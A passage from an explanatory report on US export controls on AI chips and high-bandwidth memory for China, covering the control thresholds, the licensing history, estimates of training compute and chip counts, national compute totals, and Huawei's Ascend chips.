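# Chip Export Controls in US-China Negotiations over AI

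## The chips, the memory and the rules that restrict them

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the processors and memory needed to train the most capable AI models. The Chinese government wants these restrictions eased. They now come up in trade talks between the two countries, in their dispute over rare earths (metals, mostly refined in China, that are used in magnets, motors and weapons), and alongside talks on AI safety.

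The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls and justifies them on military grounds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists weapons design, military decision-making and high-tech surveillance among the ways China could use AI models trained on advanced chips.

### What the hardware does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers and combines them with the weights. Almost all of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, over and over. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate operation. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small units that do them in parallel. Nvidia's H200, a chip that comes up often in the negotiations, performs about 990 trillion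 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting the multiplication and the addition separately.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output was from the right one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is far too big a job for one chip. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

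Inference is running the finished model to produce output, without changing its weights. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training did, but a popular service has to produce millions of answers a day. Training now also involves inference, because developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it according to which attempts succeeded. A chip that is good at inference is therefore of some use for training too.

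In both cases the arithmetic units sit idle if numbers do not arrive from memory quickly enough. The usual remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips connected vertically through the silicon and mounted beside the processor in the same package. HBM is faster mainly because its interface is wider. Ordinary memory sits on a circuit board, which has room for only about 384 data lines per processor, according to Micron, one of the companies that make HBM. A single stack of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, has a 1,024-bit interface and moves more than 1.2 terabytes a second, according to a Siemens (2026) guide for chip designers. For the next generation, HBM4, Micron gives a figure of over 2.8 terabytes a second. A processor carries several stacks. HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard memory, according to *The Memory Wall*, by the chip research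 firm SemiAnalysis.

No single company makes a finished AI chip. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the processors but don't own the factories that make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the silicon. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. A packaging plant, often TSMC's, then joins the processor and memory. An Nvidia chip can go from Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States.

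### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The United States claims authority over that chip through the foreign direct product rule. The rule has several versions, each written for a particular combination of goods and destinations, but they share a basic test, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A product made abroad falls under US export law if it depends on American technology and is on its way to a destination or user that the rule names. It depends on American technology if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.

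TSMC needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a processor to a customer in China if the processor is fast enough to be on the US control list, even if no American company is party to the sale. The requirement applies because TSMC's factory in Taiwan uses etching and deposition machines that come from American suppliers or were built with American technology. BIS considers practically all chip factories to have such equipment. In 2024, writing about a related rule on chipmaking machinery, it concluded that one can presume any integrated circuit to have passed through at least one qualifying American tool.

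A manufacturer may not know what a customer's design can do, so BIS gave manufacturers a rule of thumb in 2023. If a company headquartered in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the manufacturer should assume that it needs a licence until it establishes otherwise.

The chip rule has also expanded geographically. The October 2022 version applied to goods bound for China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to some forty other countries from which it feared chips might be diverted to China, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. BIS said it included these companies because Chinese firms might set up data centres in third countries and train their models there.

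US export controls can also cover Chinese-designed chips if they were made with US software or machinery. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risks violating those controls. Possible penalties include fines, loss of export privileges and imprisonment, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a notice from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

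### What counts as a controlled chip

BIS keeps a list of goods that need a licence. AI chips are in entry 3A090, and a controlled chip, in the exact sense, is one that meets the thresholds in paragraph (a) or (b) of that entry. The thresholds use two measures. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes it because most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and without a correction a maker could raise or lower the score by choosing which speed to quote. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit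 numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest value.

Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,368. The H200 does about 989.5 trillion, which gives 15,832. (Nvidia's advertising often shows double that speed, achieved by skipping zeros in the data. The rule disregards this trick.)

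The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors. The two measures give four tests, and a chip that meets any one of them is controlled.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090(a), first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090(a), second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
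| 3A090(b), first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090(b), second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining several smaller permitted chips to match the power of one forbidden chip. Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip of 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 on about 826 square millimetres of silicon, a density of 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would be controlled under the density test. If Nvidia cut it into four, each part would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the entry altogether. Buyers could therefore still get around the rule, but they would have to wire four times as many chips together.

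Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the controls if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. This exemption covers most gaming hardware.

Exporters can still export a listed chip with permission from BIS, which depends on the licensing policy in force. For most controlled chips bound for China, that policy is a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason not to. A milder procedure has applied since 2023 to data-centre chips in paragraph (b), which BIS regards as less powerful but still useful to a well-funded developer. The exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed chips up to roughly the level of the H200 case by case. In negotiations, Washington can therefore offer relief by changing the licensing policy without changing any of the thresholds.

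In December 2024 BIS added a separate test for memory, in paragraph (c) of the same entry. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, where the area is that of the stack or its package. An HBM3E stack that moves 1,200 gigabytes a second would need an area of at least 600 square millimetres to avoid the control. Real stacks cover about 120, so there is little prospect of cutting a modern stack's bandwidth enough to meet the limit.

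The Bureau of Industry and Security's memory controls have two exceptions. Older and slower HBM, below a density of 3.3, may go to packaging plants in China if the exporter is American or from an allied country and the shipment meets strict conditions, which can include counting the stacks sent and returned. The memory test also does not apply to HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, because the processor's thresholds apply instead. HBM could therefore still enter China as part of an H20 after December 2024, but a Chinese chipmaker could no longer buy the same memory separately.

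### Designing to the threshold

When a threshold is published, manufacturers can work out exactly how much performance to remove from a chip. The rule of October 2022 used an earlier form of TPP, with the same figure of 4,800, but it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then modified its next and much faster chip, the H100, in the same way. The resulting H800 kept the H100's TPP of nearly 16,000 but had a 400-gigabyte link. A slower link hampers large training runs, but engineers can partly work around it, and BIS acknowledged a year later that chips outside its first rule offered nearly comparable capability for training.

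The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the link-speed condition. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, so the A800 and H800 both became controlled chips. The rule also added a density measure, which Baker McKenzie described to clients at the time as a response to clusters of smaller chips. The National Law Review gave a similar account.

Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the first test of paragraph (b) starts. A chip between 1,600 and 2,400 must also have a density below 3.2 to avoid the restriction. The H20's density is 2.9 because Nvidia built it on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres. The same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence. This time Nvidia gave up computing speed, leaving the H20 with about 15 per cent of the H200's,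 but kept the fast memory, which TPP does not measure. The H20 is therefore poor for training but rather good for inference.

Whether this was evasion or compliance is partly a matter of opinion. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, a guide last updated in May 2026, quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the first two rules, as saying in December 2023 that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China below the top tier. But that month Raimondo also warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day. Under any threshold short of a total ban, some company will build the best chip still permitted.

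The government can restrict that chip by changing the published thresholds or, more quickly, by telling the manufacturer that it needs a licence. In April 2025 it used the quicker method and wrote to Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. A chip can therefore require a licence for China without meeting any of the four tests. In July the administration told Nvidia that it could resume sales, and in August it announced that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Becher gives dates for the halt and the reversal, and describes the fee as unprecedented.

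In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security fitted its rule to existing chips instead of the reverse. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The bandwidth limit covers memory speed, which TPP leaves out. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well over the limit.

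The H200 remains a controlled chip, and export licences for it carry heavy conditions. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples on US soil before export. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to be shipped to America first to qualify.

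### The measures in order

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It would also have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule delayed compliance with most of its requirements until 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime.

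The replacement took eighteen months, and the law was unclear while companies waited. Pillsbury, a law firm, said its clients were left to judge the risk themselves. The uncertainty arose partly because the Diffusion Rule had moved older provisions to new places in the regulations, including the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. This raised the question of whether that requirement lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that BIS considered the requirement still in force.

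The Diffusion Rule formally ended with a rule on remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept the expanded, worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

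US documents since September 2026 use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", though the chips are the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the new term. It also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the remote-access rule, which is unusual because the Bureau normally drafts these rules itself.

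| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China; the A100 and H100 need licences. |
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes the TPP and density thresholds, in force from 17 November; the A800 and H800 need licences. |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS extends the controls to HBM sold separately, with compliance due by 31 December. |
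| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule; it drops enforcement on 13 May 2025 and formally rescinds most of the rule on 19 November 2026. |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, and exports to China stop. |
| July and August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume, then announces a 15 per cent fee on them. |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. |
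| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. |

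## How many chips it takes to train a frontier model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single multiplication or addition. A chip's data sheet gives its speed in FLOP per second, and training compute is the total at that speed across thousands of chips running for weeks. Researchers write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros, or a trillion trillion.

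Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers often keep some of these figures secret, but either pair is enough for a rough estimate.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it processes a token in training, each weight (developers also say "parameter") takes part in one multiply-accumulate, which is two operations. This produces the model's guess at the next token. The computer then goes back through the model, layer by layer, to find out how to adjust the weights. For each weight, it works out how much the error would change if the weight were different. It also works out how much the error would change if the number that the weight multiplied were different, because it needs that answer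 for the layer before. Those are two more multiply-accumulates, or four operations. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out some arithmetic, mainly the comparisons a model makes between tokens, which require a lot of computation when the text is very long. It also needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, a design that most large Chinese models now use. These models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The formula counts only the weights that a token passes through, which are called active parameters.

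The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, the long main phase in which a model learns to predict text.

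Developers use the hardware formula to plan training runs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean team that expected to have 512 Nvidia B200s for about 70 days, calculated how many operations the chips could perform in that time, and chose a model design to fit. At 35 per cent of the B200's peak 16-bit throughput, the total would have been about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

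The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It is an old model by now, but the company published unusually complete figures for it, so both formulas can be applied to the same run. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The model formula gives

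6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

This is a useful check on DeepSeek's claims, though too coarse to catch a small misstatement. If the company had hidden most of its chip-hours, the implied speed would probably have come out implausibly high, perhaps above what the chip can physically do. The utilisation figure also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak the chips ran at only about 17 per cent.

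DeepSeek's run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. The company estimated that the full training cost $5.576 million, assuming an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure became famous as the price of catching up with American models, although DeepSeek warned in its report that it excludes earlier research and experiments.

### Newer models

Chinese developers still publish enough to estimate how much compute many of their training runs used. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4-Pro model, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3.

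Moonshot released its next model, the even larger Kimi K3, in July 2026. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so each training token takes a little over twice as much arithmetic as in V4-Pro. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The leading American companies publish much less. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a database of training runs, lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so companies have probably done larger runs that outsiders can't measure. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. This is a reasonable last resort, but it could overestimate how many chips an unusually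 efficient model used.

Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That ratio exaggerates the difference between the best US and Chinese models. The V4-Pro figure leaves out everything after pre-training, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The most capable model in either country is not always the one trained with the most compute.

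### From compute to chips

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the number of chips for a run:

chips ≈ training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Suppose a developer wants to train a model in 90 days using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4, and its chips run at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's did. An H200 peaks at 989.5 trillion operations a second, so it does about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and the developer needs about 186,000 of them. With H20s, which peak at 148 trillion operations a second, it needs about 1.24 million.

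| Pre-training or training run | FLOP | H200s for 90 days | H20s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 7,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 8,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 | 24,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 186,000 | 1,240,000 |

By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H200s running for 90 days yield about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute, but enough to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 eight times or V4-Pro nearly three times. An export licence for 10,000 chips can therefore look trivial compared with the largest American run but generous compared with what Chinese developers have managed so far.

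These counts are sensitive to the assumed utilisation. At 15 per cent, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, the Grok-sized run needs about 433,000 H200s or 2.9 million H20s. The length of the run matters just as much, and a developer that can wait 180 days needs half as many chips. Runs have been getting longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a developer can't extend a run indefinitely, because a rival that starts later will have better chips and methods and may still finish first.

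### Why the links between chips matter

The formula treats 186,000 chips as one very fast chip. In practice, developers usually load several copies of the model onto different groups of chips and give each group different text. After every step, the groups have to combine their corrections before continuing, so one slow connection can delay the whole run.

A single copy of the model is also too big for one chip. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over many chips, and each token had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back, layer after layer. The H800's slower link was supposed to hinder this kind of traffic.

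DeepSeek's engineers got around much of the problem. They arranged the work so that each chip could calculate on one batch of data while sending another, and they wrote their own code for moving data between servers. They also limited how many servers each token could go to. By their account, almost all of the communication happened while the chips were calculating. Denain and Wu still use a lower utilisation figure for H800s than Epoch AI normally does, because the H800 has weaker links and memory than the H100.

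Links between chips matter for inference too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot AI stores at four bits each, so the weights alone would fill the memory of about ten H200s. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more closely connected chips.

The estimate of 1.24 million H20s is probably too low. Fast memory may well let each H20 reach a higher share of its modest peak performance, but a developer would have to connect, power and maintain almost seven times as many chips as with H200s, and no company has reported training on anywhere near that many.

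### The final run is a small part of the work

The published figures for training compute cover only the run that produced the finished model. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Some larger runs fail or turn out badly, and the developer never releases the result. DeepSeek considered it notable that it never had to return to an earlier save while training V3. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data, which requires running inference on the same chips.

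Denain and Wu tried to measure how much all this adds. They had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose the same kind of spending. Denain and Wu estimated the compute behind each company's released models, converted it to dollars using a range of rental prices and utilisation rates, and divided the result by the company's total spending on R&D computing.

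| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training compute is very uncertain. Without that model family, the company's share drops to about 12 per cent. The table also measures spending, and a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D money on something other than the final runs.

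Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems, has further increased the need for chips. DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training (everything after it learned to predict text and handle long documents) took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. Kimi K3's post-training was much larger. Moonshot trained nine specialised models and then merged what they had learned into one, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It also created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers in which its models could practise or take tests. Most of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

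AI companies also need chips to serve their users. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between R&D and serving its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of compute.

Together, these shares give a rough estimate for a whole company. A Grok-sized run uses 186,000 H200s for a quarter of a year, or about 46,000 chip-years. If a company does one such run a year and it accounts for a tenth of R&D, R&D needs about 460,000 H200s year-round. If serving users takes as many chips as R&D, the total is about 920,000. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it mixes shares from different years and treats shares of spending as shares of computation. But it suggests that a company competing at that level needs several times as many chips as its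 largest run uses.

### How much computing each country has

Epoch AI's estimates for the leading American developers, measured in H100-equivalents, are in this range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. An H200 counts as 1 and an H20 as about 0.15. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

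Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years.

Estimates for China are less certain. Epoch AI estimates from recorded sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the number smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total.

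That implies China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, not much more than OpenAI was using by itself. This would be enough for ten Grok-sized runs at once, but nobody can use all the chips this way because they belong to many companies, sit in many places and are already in use for other work. A single Chinese developer would therefore struggle to gather enough chips for a very large run and still have enough left for its research and its users.

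The largest single sites show the same difference. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, updated in November 2026. Under the assumptions used above, a Grok-sized run would take almost seven months there, and probably longer in practice because Huawei's chips have weaker memory and software. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity, so it could do the run in about two weeks.

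### Whether better algorithms make chips unimportant

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that clever engineering could replace chips, and Kimi K3 revived the argument. Shortly before K3's release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then released K3, and early assessments placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though behind the best American models. The Decoder reports that Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, saw this as a challenge to the assumption that computing power determines capability, which underlies both the export controls and the American investment boom.

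There is good evidence that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more efficient. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each operation as K2's did. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its very speculative guess for OpenAI's earlier o1 is ten times that.

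The main reply is that the other side can use better algorithms too. Suppose one developer has 10,000 H200s and another has 100,000. If both adopt a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient, they can do what would have taken 25,000 and 250,000 chips before, so the ratio is still ten to one. Efficiency narrows the gap only if the developer with fewer chips gains more from it, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways that could happen.

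The smaller developer might invent better methods. A company that is short of chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas, and it loses less when they fail. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes chips, and some inventions help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI points out that many of the most important inventions, including the reasoning models that DeepSeek later imitated, came from companies with plenty of compute.

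Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it, and several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. But US developers can also copy Chinese ones, whose methods are especially easy to copy because they publish detailed reports and release their weights. A developer that copies a method still has to do its own training run, which takes perhaps three months, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. Copying probably doesn't remove the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

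Training on a stronger model's answers, loosely called distillation, helps developers who are behind more than those who lead, since somebody has to build the stronger model first. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says that MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these could have given MiniMax about 100 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. The savings from distillation are hard to measure. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on a sixth as many tokens as comparable models and beat them, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. American companies can also limit distillation by not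 giving others access to their best models.

Moonshot's choices fit the view that efficiency gains complement chips. The company took its 2.5-fold efficiency gain and also increased the arithmetic per token, since K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open developers have neglected the scale of pre-training and will fall further behind the best closed models unless they catch up on it.

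The reply is weaker if the controls are meant to keep China from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a weapon. Efficiency gains reduce the number of chips needed to reach that level, whatever the Americans do with theirs. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The cost of training a model to a given level falls too. A limit on chips can therefore delay a particular capability, but the government has to keep lowering the limit for it to remain effective.

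## Memory and the limits of China's own AI chips

Counting chips by arithmetic speed leaves out memory, which often limits how much of that speed a developer can use. China's chipmakers are particularly short of fast memory.

### Why a fast processor waits for memory

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The weights are much too large for the small memory inside the processor, so the chip has to read all the active weights from HBM again for every token. DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters take up 37 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, which allows at most

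4,800 GB per second ÷ 37 GB ≈ 130 passes a second.

An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, enough for about 108 passes. The full V3 model doesn't fit on one chip of either type, but the ratio is the same when several chips share the reading.

Each pass takes about 74 billion operations, two for each active weight. At 130 passes a second, the H200 does 9.6 trillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The H20 runs at about 5 per cent of its 16-bit peak. It has 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83 per cent of its bandwidth, so for a single conversation it is almost as fast.

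Operators use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by serving many conversations together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each. If every conversation used the same weights, an H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 19 conversations and an H200 at about 103. In practice, reading from memory remains a limit beyond those numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a bigger batch uses more of the experts, so the chip has more weights to read. The chip also has to read each conversation's KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text.

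When a chip reads a prompt, it has all the tokens at the start and can process thousands of them each time it reads the weights from memory, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Engineers call this stage prefill, and the writing stage decode. Pre-training is similar to prefill because the text already exists. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of decode, so slow memory slows training too. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that the cheaper memory used in graphics cards and phones is unsuitable for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning.

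### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches deep holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals and power between layers. It glues each wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and cuts it into separate dies. It then stacks the dies, often eight or twelve high, and joins them with tiny solder bumps. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the stack beside the processor on a densely wired piece of silicon.

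Small error rates add up in a stack. If each layer has a 95 per cent chance of being sound and correctly joined, an eight-layer stack works 66 per cent of the time and a twelve-layer stack 54 per cent. At 99 per cent per layer, the figures are 92 and 89 per cent. Manufacturers test dies before stacking them, but a fault in a late step still wastes all the good dies underneath.

The December 2024 controls cut off sales of finished HBM to China, but restrictions on the tools for making it are less complete. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia lists the main steps in stacking chips and shows whether export controls cover the machines used for each.

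| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines are; Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting the wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Attaching wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
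| Bonding dies copper to copper, without solder | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the result | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Patel and colleagues add that the restrictions cover advanced Korean machines for joining HBM3 layers, but older machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, expecting Washington to put it on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS left CXMT off the list, and it was still off in September 2025.

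### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table compares its Ascend series with Nvidia's two chips. The specifications come from Epoch AI, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* and CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese summary of brokers' research. The last column repeats the DeepSeek-V3 calculation.

| Chip | Volume supply | 8-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Most V3 passes a second |
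|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 296 | 4.0 | 108 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 130 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | no 8-bit floating-point mode | 3.2 | 86 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 43 |
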